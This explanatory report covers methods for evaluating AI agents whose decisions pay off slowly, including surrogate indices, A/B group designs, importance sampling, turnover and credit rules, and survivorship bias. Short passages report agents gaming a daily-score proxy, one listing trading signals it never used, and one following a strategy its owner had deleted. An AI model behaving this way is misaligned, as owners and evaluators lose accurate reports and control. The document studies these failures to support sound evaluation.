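Claude Fable 5.1 tended to add cover to protect customers as a quarter went on, whether or not customers were leaving. In customer-loss quarters, it had cover on 23.3% of customers' product lines on day 14 and on 36.5% by day 88, a rise of 13.2 percentage points. In normal quarters, which had no such losses to learn from, its cover rose by 25.6 points, from 13.4% to 39.0%. An evaluator who saw only the customer-loss quarters could have mistaken this drift for learning from losses.

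The estimate of learning is the rise under customer loss minus the rise in normal quarters. For Fable 5.1 it is −12.4 points (95% interval: −34.8 to +9.8). None of the 15 models that Bansal and colleagues tested this way had an interval entirely above zero, but with 18 runs of each kind, the test could easily miss real learning. Claude Fable 5.2's estimate was +20.2 points, and even its interval extended to −3.8.

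The test also misses anything learned before day 14. In one run, Gemini 4 Argon covered two customers on day 2. On day 10 it noticed that the other four had roughly halved their orders while the first two had not, and it covered those four that morning. This is a clear case of learning from consequences, but cover was already complete by day 14, so it could not rise after that.

### Training on daily scores

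A developer who wants faster feedback can score each day's decision by itself. Bansal and colleagues first trained a model this way on one task, reordering onions. Its daily scores rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the improvement didn't carry over to other businesses.

The daily score left out how onion orders affected the rest of the business. Products on the same truck share a delivery fee, leftover stock ages into the following days, and cash spent on onions can't pay for cover. The score rewarded large orders, and in early versions up to 306 cases a quarter were refused at the storage dock.

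The researchers then trained a model on complete continuations. They restored a morning between day 60 and day 85 of an archived run, let the model continue to the end, and rewarded it only if it finished with more profit than the archived run. Four continuations from the same day-60 morning ended between −$3,737 and −$2,725, against −$3,632 in the archived run. All four had the same past and later random events, so the spread of about $1,000 came from the decisions after day 60.

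After training, the model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter on a business it had never seen, compared with $5,984 before training. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the benefit is uncertain. The trained model did switch off customers' cover less often, about once a quarter instead of six times. Training started no earlier than day 60, so the model couldn't learn about effects that take more than 30 days to appear.

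Running every alternative to the end takes a lot of computation. Having another model read the record and judge each step takes less. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, tested such a judge on household tasks in a text game, such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. When the judge read the whole record and was asked whether an action had helped, it gave useful steps an average score of 0.66 and steps that changed nothing 0.30. When asked whether the task would succeed, it gave them 0.63 and 0.58, because all the steps in a record share one outcome. Adding the first kind of score to training raised a small model's success rate from 72.8% to 82.9%, while adding the second lowered it to 69.3%.

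The judge sees only what happened after the decision and has to guess what would have happened after a different one. This is easy when a mug has to be hot before it goes on the table, but much harder when a restaurant cuts its order and the records don't show why.

### Fixed groups and reassigned groups

A real business can't restart to try a different decision, but a company with many customers can treat some of them differently. The standard method is an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the existing version of a service (A) or a new one (B). Such tests often last two weeks or less, which is too short to detect slow changes in behaviour.

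On Google search, users who see many poor advertisements gradually stop looking at them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running the same test for months doesn't isolate this change in behavior. The immediate effect of the version being tested also varies with the season and with other updates, and even small variations can hide a slow change in users.

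Their solution uses two groups that both receive version B. One keeps the same users for the whole experiment. The other gets a new random set of users every day, from a large pool that normally receives A. On any given day, both groups see the same version in the same season, but only the fixed group has a long history with it. The slow effect is therefore:

learned effect = fixed group's average under B − reassigned group's average under B

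Suppose a retailer uses this design to test an AI agent that writes offers to customers. On day 90, customers under the old policy place 50 orders per 1,000 people. Those who receive the agent's offers for the first time that day place 60, and those who have received them for three months place 44. The immediate effect, which is all a one-day test would measure, is +10 orders. The learned effect is −16, so the total effect is −6.

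The fixed group is a cohort, while the evaluator re-forms the reassigned group every day, like a rebalanced portfolio. With share returns, the gap between the two methods comes from compounding. Here the gap measures the slow effect, because the groups differ systematically only in length of exposure.

In ten Google experiments, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this change was good for both users and the business. Each study took about three months, so even Google had few past studies to use in predicting the next result.

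The design also needs a large pool of users and changes to the testing system. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler method for Microsoft's tests, which subtracts the gap between B and A at the start of an ordinary test from the gap late in the test. The test for drift in SMB Bench uses the same kind of subtraction. Microsoft's method needs no reassigned group and detects smaller effects, but a seasonal change in B's effect can look like learning.

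A Microsoft experiment shows why early results can mislead. The company replaced a link to Outlook.com on its news page with a button that opened a mail app, and clicks on the button rose by 28%. The increase shrank quickly each day. Users had apparently clicked because they expected the old link, and Microsoft stopped the test early.

Keeping the same users has a statistical cost as well, because a person who visits every day this week will probably do so next week, and the extra days add little new information. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, give this formula for YouTube's tests:

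width after T days / width after one day = √(1/T + ρ(T − 1)/T)

When measuring the number of daily users, running the test for 14 days made the confidence interval only 24% narrower than running it for one day. With new users every day, it would have been 73% narrower. This implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.55 between the same user's results on different days. At that correlation, the interval can't become more than about 26% narrower, however long the test runs. Adding users therefore narrows the interval more than adding days, although only a longer test can reveal a slow effect.

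Li and Yu assume that users don't affect one another, but many business agents would break that assumption. If a purchasing agent sends its last tomatoes to restaurants in one group, those in the other group go short. A wholesaler with many warehouses could assign warehouses instead of customers to each group, but it would have far fewer units to compare.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

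When an evaluator can't wait, an early measurement can stand in for the late one. Statisticians call this a *surrogate outcome*. Doctors, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival in cancer trials. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction:

μ(s, x) = average late outcome of past cases with early results s and starting characteristics x

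effect = average μ in the treated group − average μ in the control group

The past cases provide the link between early and late results, and the experiment provides the early results. The method gives the true long-run effect under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** among cases with the same starting characteristics, the treatment was as good as random. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** for cases with the same early results and starting characteristics, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help to predict the late outcome. In particular, the treatment's whole effect has to pass through the early results.
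- **Comparability:** early results predict late outcomes equally well in the past cases and in the experiment.

Athey and colleagues use clickbait to show how surrogacy can fail. Suppose an agent writes advertisements, and an evaluator compares its clickbait with an informative advertisement. The figures are for 1,000 viewers each:

| | Clicks | People who stay on the site | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
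| Informative advertisement | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Clickbait | 150 | 30 | 6 |

In this example, clickbait raises clicks from 100 to 150 but lowers purchases from 10 to 6. If 10% of clicks led to a purchase in the past, an index of clicks alone wrongly predicts that purchases will rise to 15. An index that counts the people who stay on the site correctly predicts 6, if 30 people stay and 20% of those who stay have always bought something. More early measurements usually make surrogacy more plausible, but an evaluator can't confirm it without seeing late outcomes.

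Surrogacy can also fail even when the treatment works entirely through the early results. Some people have more free time, so they use a service more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year. An index fitted to data from such people will overestimate how much extra use this week increases use next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this error can give the long-run effect the wrong sign.

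Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment that had followed people at four California sites for nine years. They hid the late outcomes at one site, Riverside, and used the other three to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later employment. Data from the first six quarters were enough to produce an estimate close to Riverside's actual nine-year effect, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. But the smaller standard error depends on the method's assumptions and doesn't account for the risk that they are wrong.

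Companies' experience is mixed but fairly encouraging. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, most from online platforms. They largely agreed that effects rarely change sign over time, and that an outcome's early value is often hard to beat as a predictor of its later value. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

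A surrogate index can agree with long-run results in most tests and still miss many improvements, because most tests have no clear winner. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that a surrogate index identified 65% of the changes that Netflix would have adopted after two months. Of the changes the index picked, 79% were also winners at two months. If 20 of 200 tests had a winner, an index with these rates would find 13, miss seven and wrongly pick three or four others, but it would still be right in about 95% of the tests.

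The short-run and long-run effects of a decision sometimes have opposite signs, especially when a company changes the quality of what people see. Facebook removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more content. After two years they were less active than other users.

Sigerson and colleagues also point out that a permanent change breaks the surrogacy assumption, because it continues to affect users after the early measurements end. The same is true of an AI agent that stays in use. Its decisions in month six affect the year's result, and first-month measurements can't include them. The participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments can show whether a surrogate works.

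### Reweighting old decisions

A company may have years of records from an old agent and want to know how a new one would have done. *Importance sampling* estimates this by giving more weight to records of actions the new agent would take more often than the old one did, and less weight to those it would take less often. Suppose the old agent delivered short in 50% of shortages and covered the rest, and the new one would deliver short in 20%. Each recorded short delivery gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and each covered shortage gets 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The weighted average of the recorded results estimates the new agent's average result.

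For a series of decisions, the evaluator multiplies their weights. After 20 shortages, a typical record, with ten short deliveries, has a weight of 0.4¹⁰ × 1.6¹⁰, or about 0.01. A record in which the old agent covered all 20 has a weight of about 12,000. A few huge values therefore dominate the average, and most samples don't contain them.

The *effective sample size* measures how much information remains:

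effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

In this example the average squared weight is 1.36 for one decision and 1.36ᴴ for H independent decisions. With 1,000 records, the effective sample size is therefore roughly 1,000 / 1.36ᴴ:

| Decisions in each record | Effective sample size of 1,000 records |
|---|---|
| 1 | 735 |
| 5 | 215 |
| 10 | 46 |
| 20 | 2 |

With one such decision a day for 90 days, the company would need about a trillion recorded quarters to learn as much as from one quarter with the new agent. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, calls this problem the "curse of the horizon". It is especially severe for language models because every word or part of a word a model writes is a separate choice with its own ratio. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the product of these ratios is the correct adjustment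 in theory, but using it directly can make training unstable. The usual remedy is to limit the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased.

Another approach avoids the long product by weighting each situation and action according to how often the two agents would reach it. This makes long records more useful, but *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) explains that if the old agent never took a particular action in some situation, more records from it won't guarantee a correct estimate. If the old agent never bought emergency crates, for example, its records can't show how restaurants respond to full deliveries during a shortage.

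Many companies also lack the probabilities needed to compute the weights. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that their records may mix several prompts, settings and versions of an agent. The paper's method trains a model of the environment on the old records and lets the new agent act inside it. This allows something like replay without a hand-built simulator, but when the new agent makes a choice that the old agents never made, the model's prediction of how customers would respond is still a guess.

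## Turnover: crediting decisions that later decisions undo

An agent that buys a share on Monday may sell it on Wednesday. If the outcome window is 60 days, the last 58 days of results come from a share the agent no longer owns. The evaluator could count those results towards Monday's purchase, count them against Wednesday's sale, or ignore them. If the agent trades often, this choice affects almost every decision in the record.

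### What turnover measures and costs

Turnover is the rate at which an agent replaces its earlier choices. For one round of trading in a portfolio, the usual formula is:

τ = ½ Σ |w*ₖ − wₖ|

Here wₖ is the fraction of the portfolio in share *k* just before the trade, and w*ₖ is the fraction just after it. Suppose an agent with $10,000 changes its weights in three shares from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 30% and 40%. The changes are 20, 0 and 20 points, so turnover is half their sum, 20%, or $2,000. The formula halves the sum because each dollar moved is counted twice, once as a sale and once as a purchase.

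This $2,000 trade costs 60 cents at 3 basis points per dollar switched. *Do Investors Trade Too Much?* (Odean, 1999) estimated that customers of a US discount broker paid about 5.9% to sell one share and buy another, which would be $118 on this trade. If the agent expects the new share to beat the old one by 1 percentage point, the switch should gain $20, which justifies the lower cost but not the higher one. An agent that makes a switch of this size every ten trading days replaces its whole portfolio about five times a year, which costs 0.15% of the portfolio at the low rate and almost 30% at the high one.

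A turnover figure means little without the period it covers. The AI agent in *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) picked lists of 20 US shares. On average, 57.4% of the names were new in each next-day list, and 72.3% in each next-week list. Replacing 57.4% of a portfolio every trading day amounts to about 145 full replacements a year, which would cost 4.3% a year even at 3 basis points per full replacement. Replacing 72.3% once a week amounts to only about 38. Counting new names gives the same answer as the formula if all 20 holdings are equal, but it misses a trade that halves one holding and doubles another.

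### Three rules for giving credit

Suppose an agent has $1,000 in cash. On Monday it spends all of it on share A at $100. On Wednesday it sells A at $104 and puts the $1,040 into share B. Sixty days later A trades at $120 and B is up 10%, so the account holds $1,144. For simplicity, there are no trading costs, the baseline earns nothing, and prices don't change in the two days between the ends of the two windows.

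**The fixed-window rule** scores every choice over its full window, even if the agent reversed it:

F = R(t, t + T) − R_B(t, t + T)

R is the return on the share between two dates, R_B is the baseline's return, t is the date of the choice and T is the horizon. Buying A scores +20% and buying B scores +10%. The purchases were $1,000 and $1,040, so these scores come to $304, but the account gained only $144. The rule counts the same money twice, once in A and once in B. To correct this, the evaluator must also score the sale of A as a choice. A rose another 15.4% after Wednesday, so selling it gave up $160, and $304 − $160 = $144.

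**The holding-period rule** counts results only while the agent owns the share:

H = R(t, u) − R_B(t, u)

Here u is the date of the sale, or the end of the window if that comes first. Monday's purchase earns 4%, or $40, and Wednesday's earns 10%, or $104.

**The frozen-portfolio rule** compares the actual portfolio with the one the agent held at the start, left untouched:

Z = R_actual − Σ wₖ₀Rₖ

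The sum is the return on the starting portfolio, with each share's return over the whole period weighted by its starting fraction. An evaluator can also freeze the portfolio just before each decision. The account would have stayed at $1,000 without Monday's trade and reached $1,200 with that trade alone, so the trade gets +$200. Wednesday's switch then lowered the result from $1,200 to $1,144, so it gets −$56.

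| | Monday: buy A | Wednesday: switch to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding-period rule | +$40 | +$104 | +$144 |
| Portfolio frozen before each decision | +$200 | −$56 | +$144 |

Both methods give the same total but opposite results for Wednesday's switch. Measuring by holding period shows two profitable purchases but can't show that the agent sold the better share, whereas freezing the portfolio before each decision can. Freezing is the same calculation as restarting a simulated business with a fixed rule in charge afterwards. Here the rule is never to trade again, so the effects of the separate decisions add up. Freezing also assigns trading costs to the decisions that caused them. At 5.9%, Wednesday's switch would have cost another $61.

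However, Monday's +$200 includes A's rise over 58 days that the agent may never have planned for. If it bought A to profit from an announcement on Tuesday, the later rise was luck, and the $40 is a better measure of its prediction. The record should therefore include how long the agent meant to hold each purchase.

The holding-period rule also lets the agent influence which returns the evaluator sees, because the agent chooses when to sell. Suppose an agent buys ten stocks, sells five as soon as they are up 4%, and keeps the other five, which have fallen 10%. Its completed trades average +4%, while all ten average −3%. The evaluator can avoid this problem by including open positions, valued at current prices.

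Outside finance, the evaluator sometimes has no choice of rule. A share still has a price after the agent sells it, but if an agent approves a software change and removes it two weeks later, the evaluator cannot count the defects the change would have caused over six months. A decision's effects may also continue after the agent reverses it. If the tomato wholesaler makes short deliveries for only a week, a one-week holding period would miss nearly all of the lost orders.

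### Shares bought against shares sold

Odean applied the fixed-window rule to 10,000 accounts at the discount broker. He followed 49,948 purchases and 47,535 sales between 1987 and 1993, whether or not the customers later reversed them. If customers knew something useful, the shares they bought should have beaten the shares they sold by more than the 5.9% cost of switching. Instead the shares they sold did better:

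| Trading days after the trade | Shares bought | Shares sold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1.83% | 3.19% | −1.36 points |
| 252 (one year) | 5.69% | 9.00% | −3.31 points |
| 504 (two years) | 24.00% | 27.32% | −3.32 points |

A customer who switched could therefore expect to be about 9 percentage points worse off after a year. The cost of switching accounted for nearly two-thirds of that. Most of the rest came from the shares bought, which trailed the market by 2.68 points over the year, while the shares sold beat it by 0.54.

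People also sell because they need cash, want to reduce their tax or want less risk. To remove most such cases, Odean kept only sales in which the customer sold a whole holding at a profit and, within three weeks, bought shares in a company of similar or smaller size. The one-year gap grew to 5.82 points, so those other motives probably do not explain it.

Quick reversals make this kind of comparison less informative. If a customer buys a share and sells it ten trading days later, the 84-day windows for the purchase and the sale have 74 days in common. The two scores are therefore nearly equal however the share performs, and their difference is close to zero. The most active tenth of customers had a one-year gap of 2.69 points, against 4.28 for everyone else. The active customers may have picked shares better, or their windows may have overlapped more. Odean leaves both explanations open.

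Odean repeated the test with the rebalanced method. With a one-year window, the shares bought underperformed the shares sold by 0.225 points a month, or about 2.7 points a year, so the two methods give consistent results in this case.

### Investors against their own frozen portfolios

Odean's figures describe trades, so they don't show how much trading cost an investor's whole account. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 households at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. The average household earned 16.4% and replaced 75% of its portfolio each year. But the gap between a household's return and the market's also reflects what the household held to begin with, such as shares in small companies.

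A frozen portfolio removes that effect. Barber and Odean (2001), in *Boys Will Be Boys*, used one to compare men with women, because they expected men to be more overconfident and therefore to trade more. Men did trade 45% more. According to BSI Economics, in *Gender and overconfidence bias*, the baseline was the portfolio each investor held at the start of the year. The annual figures in this table that come from monthly ones are approximate:

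| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover per year | 53% | 77% |
| Return lost to trading, before costs | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Return lost to trading, after costs | 1.72 points | 2.65 points |
| Part due to costs | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |

Both groups lost about 2.3 to 2.4 cents in costs for each dollar they switched. Men paid more in total because they switched more.

The losses before costs fit reasonably well with Odean's earlier result. If a switch loses 3.3 points over the following year, and the average switch happens halfway through the year, then 77% turnover should reduce returns by about 0.77 × 3.3 / 2 = 1.3 points. The measured loss for men was 0.8 points. The two studies used different accounts and weighted them differently, so a closer match would be surprising.

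High turnover isn't always harmful. *The performance of retail investors, trading intensity and time in the market* notes that Barber and Odean found very little difference in returns between frequent and infrequent traders before costs. Kakushadze and Tulchinsky (2015), in *Performance v. Turnover*, analysed 4,000 real trading portfolios that held US shares for between 0.7 and 19 trading days on average, and found no significant relation between turnover and return. Profit per share traded fell in proportion to turnover, so a portfolio that traded ten times as much earned about a tenth as much on each share. Any rise in trading costs would therefore reduce returns most for the portfolios that traded most.

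Later decisions can also add value. Kacperczyk, Sialm and Zheng, in *Unobserved Actions of Mutual Funds*, compared the returns of more than 2,500 US stock funds with what each would have earned by keeping its last disclosed holdings, after adjusting for expenses. From 1984 to 2003, some funds persistently did better than those holdings would have, and others persistently did worse. The gap also helped predict a fund's later performance, which would be unlikely if the gap were only noise.

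### Trading agents against simple rules

A frozen portfolio can be too easy to beat. *FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI trading agents in nine simulated futures, each running from July 2026 to December 2035. The agents could divide their money among 15 assets, including share indices, gold, oil and bitcoin. Every ten trading days they could search for new trading signals and propose new weights, at a cost of 3 basis points on each dollar switched. Two agent programs, FactorMiner and AlphaCrafter, were each paired with two language models, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and each pairing ran once in each future, for a total of 36 runs.

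Three trading rules that involve no learning served as controls. One put equal amounts into the 15 assets and never traded again. Another started the same way but restored equal weights every ten trading days. The third, an inverse-volatility rule, put more money into assets whose prices had recently moved less, so an asset with half the volatility of another got twice the weight.

| Control | Average return to 2035 | Agent runs it beat |
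|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, untouched | +22.0% | 3 of 36 |
| Equal weights, restored every ten trading days | +70.2% | 31 of 36 |
| Inverse volatility | +70.4% | 31 of 36 |

An evaluator who used only the untouched portfolio would have concluded that the agents' later decisions were valuable in 33 of 36 runs. But most of those runs did worse than regular rebalancing to equal weights, which takes no judgement. FactorMiner with GPT-5.6 Terra was the exception, averaging +77.8% and beating rebalancing in four of nine futures. The other three combinations beat it once in total. Trading costs don't explain the shortfall, since they never exceeded 1.26% of a run's starting capital.

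These results are weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen in real markets. A team of AI agents wrote the futures, all built around crises such as a war, a debt panic or a pandemic. Luo and colleagues did not draw them from a probability distribution, so "31 of 36" can't be read as an 86% chance. A generator then filled in daily prices between the written turning points, repeatedly returning each price to its planned path. Luo and colleagues warn that this may favour regular rebalancing, which profits when prices reverse. This design may explain most of the 48-point gap between the two equal-weight rules.

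Past performance also predicted future performance poorly. Luo and colleagues froze what each agent had learned by July 2026 and replayed it on market history since 2020, the same data it had learned from. FactorMiner with DeepSeek won the replay but came first in only one future and most often came last. The replay and the futures agreed on which agent was better in 17 of 54 comparisons between two agents. When Luo and colleagues ranked the agents by return relative to risk instead, the two agreed in about half the comparisons, as expected by chance. With only four agents, the reversal could easily be due to chance too.

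One run shows how an account can keep earning after the agent has stopped making real decisions. In the future with an energy crisis, AlphaCrafter with DeepSeek gained 86.3%. By the end it had deleted all its active trading signals. Its records still listed three signals, but they came from a fallback file that hadn't been updated since 2031, and the program that placed the trades never used them. For nearly the whole run, a limit on the size of each holding made its actual weights exactly equal. Restoring equal weights throughout would have gained 93.2%. An evaluator who matched the stated decisions to the account's return would have credited three signals that had no effect on it, so the record has to show what the agent did as well as what it reported.

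### Separating entries from exits

A trade can fail because the agent bought the wrong thing or because it sold at the wrong time. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these causes apart using records from two fleets that their company operated. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded small cryptocurrencies with their owners' real money for 21 days. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying and selling once at an unchanged price lost about 4.5%. The second fleet, which had between 500 and 599 agents over its history, traded contracts that follow the prices of cryptocurrencies and other assets. Most of these agents used simulated money at live prices.

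The second fleet closed 6,400 positions between 8 June and 24 July 2026. In 43.2% of them, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours. Of those, 49.3% still closed at a loss, and only 13.3% kept half of the best available gain. Barton and colleagues conclude that the agents reached profits but failed to keep them.

The 43.2% is not evidence of good entries, because prices that move at random also reach peaks. In the middle of the fleet's range, prices had an hourly standard deviation of about 0.8%, or 0.8% × √24 ≈ 3.9% over a day. A trendless price with that volatility has a 22% chance of being up at least 3% at the end of the day. Its chance of being up at least 3% at some moment during the day is twice that, 44%, because a price that has just risen 3% is as likely to finish below that level as above it.

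The exits are harder to judge from these figures. If agents held positions with no price trend for the full day, only about 14% of those that reached a 3% gain would end below their starting price. The actual figure was 49.3%, which would suggest bad exits if the agents still held the positions at the peak. But many agents may have sold before then, since the median position in a later sample lasted only about two hours.

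A better test is to keep the entries and change the exits. Barton and colleagues recalculated each position as if the agent had placed two automatic orders at the start, one to sell after a 2% loss and one to sell after a 4% gain. This improved the average result by 39 basis points per position (95% interval: 21.3 to 56.5). About 60% of the improvement came from 205 *liquidations*, in which the exchange closes a position because the agent's losses have used up its collateral. So exits mattered, mostly because a few were disastrous. The entries were no better than mediocre, since even the best of the 16 exit rules Barton and colleagues tried left an average loss of 9.5 basis points.

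In the same records, positions that lasted more than a day had a median gain of 0.23%, while those that lasted less than an hour had a median loss of 0.15%. Holding time is still a poor guide to when to exit, because a position that goes badly wrong at once also ends early, so the loss may explain the short holding time.

### When a new version takes over

An agent often changes before the results of its decisions arrive. The models in *Prediction Arena*, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, began trading on 12 January 2026. Before the end of the year, Bansal and colleagues had tested GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, 5.2, in their simulated wholesaler. A one-year window for measuring a decision made on that first day of trading was still open in early December, and when it closes, the result will apply to a model that many owners have already replaced.

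Each outcome therefore has to count towards the version that made the decision. Suppose version 1 makes 30 decisions a month from January to March and version 2 makes 30 in April, all with one-year windows. In May, version 1's decisions gain an average of 1 point and version 2's lose an average of 2. The rebalanced method averages all 120 open decisions and gives a gain of 0.25 points. An owner who reads this as version 2's result will think version 2 is doing well, although three-quarters of the decisions came from version 1.

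If version 2 can reverse version 1's choices, the evaluator can compare version 2's result with what the portfolio would have been worth if nobody had traded after the handover. Suppose version 2 inherits $10,000 of shares that would have grown to $10,800 untouched, and it ends with $10,500. Version 2 made the owner $300 worse off, even though the account grew by $500 under its control.

An agent's version includes its settings and the information it is shown, as well as its model. In Barton and colleagues' second fleet, owners set their agents' risk tolerance on a five-level slider. Each step up raised the agent's leverage (its exposure per dollar of its own money) by 0.425 on average. Agents also saw a list of the three fastest-rising assets, and they picked the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. When Barton and colleagues gave three leading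 models the same 416 recorded situations, they found no significant difference in decision quality. Changing the slider setting or lengthening the list can therefore affect results more than changing the model.

For this reason, Barton and colleagues match every trade to the prompt template and settings in force when it was made, rather than to the agent's current ones. This method can still miss the instructions the agent was following. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and it was still citing that strategy three weeks later. The evaluator therefore needs the full text the model received, including the agent's own saved notes.

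Trading conditions can also change between versions. The second fleet's fee went from 4.5 basis points per trade to 14.5 and then to 5.5, so a version that ran at 14.5 would look worse for reasons unrelated to its decisions. Barton and colleagues recalculated all results at a fee of 5.5 basis points. They also found that groups of agents with identical prompt templates ended up about $3,500 apart, so a smaller gain from a new template could easily be noise.

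A company that wants a fair comparison over a full year can keep version 1 running on a randomly chosen tenth of its cases after version 2 takes over. Both versions then face the same fees and market. If version 2 is better, the company accepts worse decisions on those cases, and the plan fails if the supplier withdraws the old model before the year ends.

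## Survivorship and missing outcomes

When a company withdraws an agent, the agent's results often disappear from the dashboard, which then shows only the agents the company kept. Gaps like this can arise in four places. The list of companies an agent chooses from may omit those that failed, the list of agents may omit unsuccessful ones, the test results may omit crashed runs, and the record may omit outcomes that haven't happened yet. If cases are missing for reasons related to their outcomes, the average of the remaining cases is misleading.

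### Companies missing from the list

A test that offers an agent only the companies listed today leaves out every company that has gone bankrupt. This raises the return of even a careless buyer, as with Wang's list of today's large companies. It also hides any skill the agent has at avoiding companies that fail.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that only two discussed survivorship bias. They add that test questions drawn from news coverage have a similar gap, because companies that fail quietly get little coverage. Evaluators can avoid the bias by using, for each date, a list of the companies that existed then.

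FINSABER rebuilds its list this way. It is the testing framework behind the earlier finding that the agents FinMem and FinAgent had no significant alpha. Previous tests had followed a few popular shares for a matter of months. Extending one of them by two months turned FinMem's reported 23% gain on Microsoft into a 22% loss.

FINSABER's developers first tested the agents on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft from 2004, or from the earliest available data, to 2024. Only on Tesla did the agents clearly earn more than simpler strategies. But those four companies had all survived and done well, so the developers then chose shares from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each one-year window, including companies that exchanges later delisted. They moved the window forward a year at a time, and each selection rule brought in between 63 and 91 different shares. Average annual returns under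 two of the rules were:

| Shares chosen each year | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 6.7% | −0.1% | 4.5% |
| Those with the strongest recent rise | 9.9% | 3.6% | 14.0% |

FinAgent's 14.0% looks like an exception, but its alpha of 6.6% a year was far from statistically significant.

FINSABER changed the dates, the length of the test and the list of shares together, so missing companies may explain only part of the decline. Both agents also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about agents built on current models.

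### The last return before a share disappears

Even if the list is complete, a company's final return may be missing. When an exchange delists a bankrupt company, the shares may be worth only a fraction of their last quoted price. *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data* (Shumway, 1997) found that the standard US database lacked correct delisting returns for most stocks delisted for negative reasons since 1962. Off-exchange prices showed that the missing losses were large. The delistings were generally surprises, so earlier prices did not reflect them.

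When a delisting return is missing, researchers now use an estimate. *Information on the preprocessed CRSP data set* (Hillert, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which assumes a loss of 30% for failed companies on the New York and American exchanges and 55% for those on Nasdaq.

Suppose an agent buys shares in 100 small companies. Ninety-five return 10%, and five fail and return −55%. The true average is 6.75%, but an evaluator who drops the failures gets 10%. If only one company fails, the true average is 9.35%, and the error shrinks from 3.25 percentage points to 0.65. Ignoring delistings therefore overstates returns most for small companies, since they fail more often. Shumway and Warther (1999) corrected for this bias in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP's Nasdaq Data* and found no evidence that small companies on Nasdaq had ever earned more than large ones.

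Most companies that disappear from the data haven't failed, however. In *The Logic of Factor Portfolios* (2026), 0.4% of monthly observations had no return for the following month. Mergers accounted for 89% of these and poor performance for 1%. The average delisting return for the mergers was +2.0%. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) assumes a loss of 100% when a delisting return is missing, which is useful as a worst case. Applying that assumption to every missing month in the first dataset would lower the average monthly return by 0.4 percentage points, mostly because it would record mergers as total losses.

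The evaluator also has to decide what happens to the money after a share is delisted. *Which Portfolios?* (2026) keeps each share until its delisting date, includes the delisting return, and assumes the proceeds earn the risk-free rate until the next yearly selection. With the cohort method, a $100 purchase that ends at $45 in month four therefore stays in the average for all twelve months. The rebalanced method removes the share after month four, so that month's average still includes the loss.

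### Agents that owners switch off

Suppose a thousand agents have no skill, and each gains or loses 10% a year with equal chance. After one year about 500 have gained and 500 have lost, and their owners switch off the losers. The agents still running have an average return of +10%, while the full starting group averages 0%. The survivors' expected return for the next year is also 0%. An evaluator can avoid this error by fixing the list of agents on the first day and keeping every agent's results, including the ones switched off.

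The bias is smaller in mutual funds, but it grows with the length of the sample because more of the bad funds have closed. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) found that looking only at survivors overstated annual performance by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples and by about 1 percentage point in samples longer than 15 years.

When failed agents are missing from the data, lucky results can also look repeatable. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown et al., 1992) showed this for funds. Suppose cautious agents gain or lose 5% a year and bold ones gain or lose 20%, all by chance. If owners switch off any agent that loses more than 10% in a year, every bold agent left after two years has gained 20% twice. The survivors that did best in the first year therefore also did best in the second, which makes their success look repeatable.

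A different rule for switching agents off can produce the opposite pattern. If owners wait two years and remove only agents that are down more than 10% overall, a bold agent that lost 20% in the first year survives only if it gained 20% in the second, so losers seem to recover. *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence* reports false reversals of this kind when survival depends on performance over several periods.

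### Unlucky agents with short records

Restoring the missing agents can introduce the opposite error if the evaluator then gives each agent equal weight. Suppose the 500 winners run for a second year:

| History | Agents | Average result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, then switched off | 500 | −10% |
| Gain, then loss | 250 | 0% |
| Gain, then gain | 250 | +10% |

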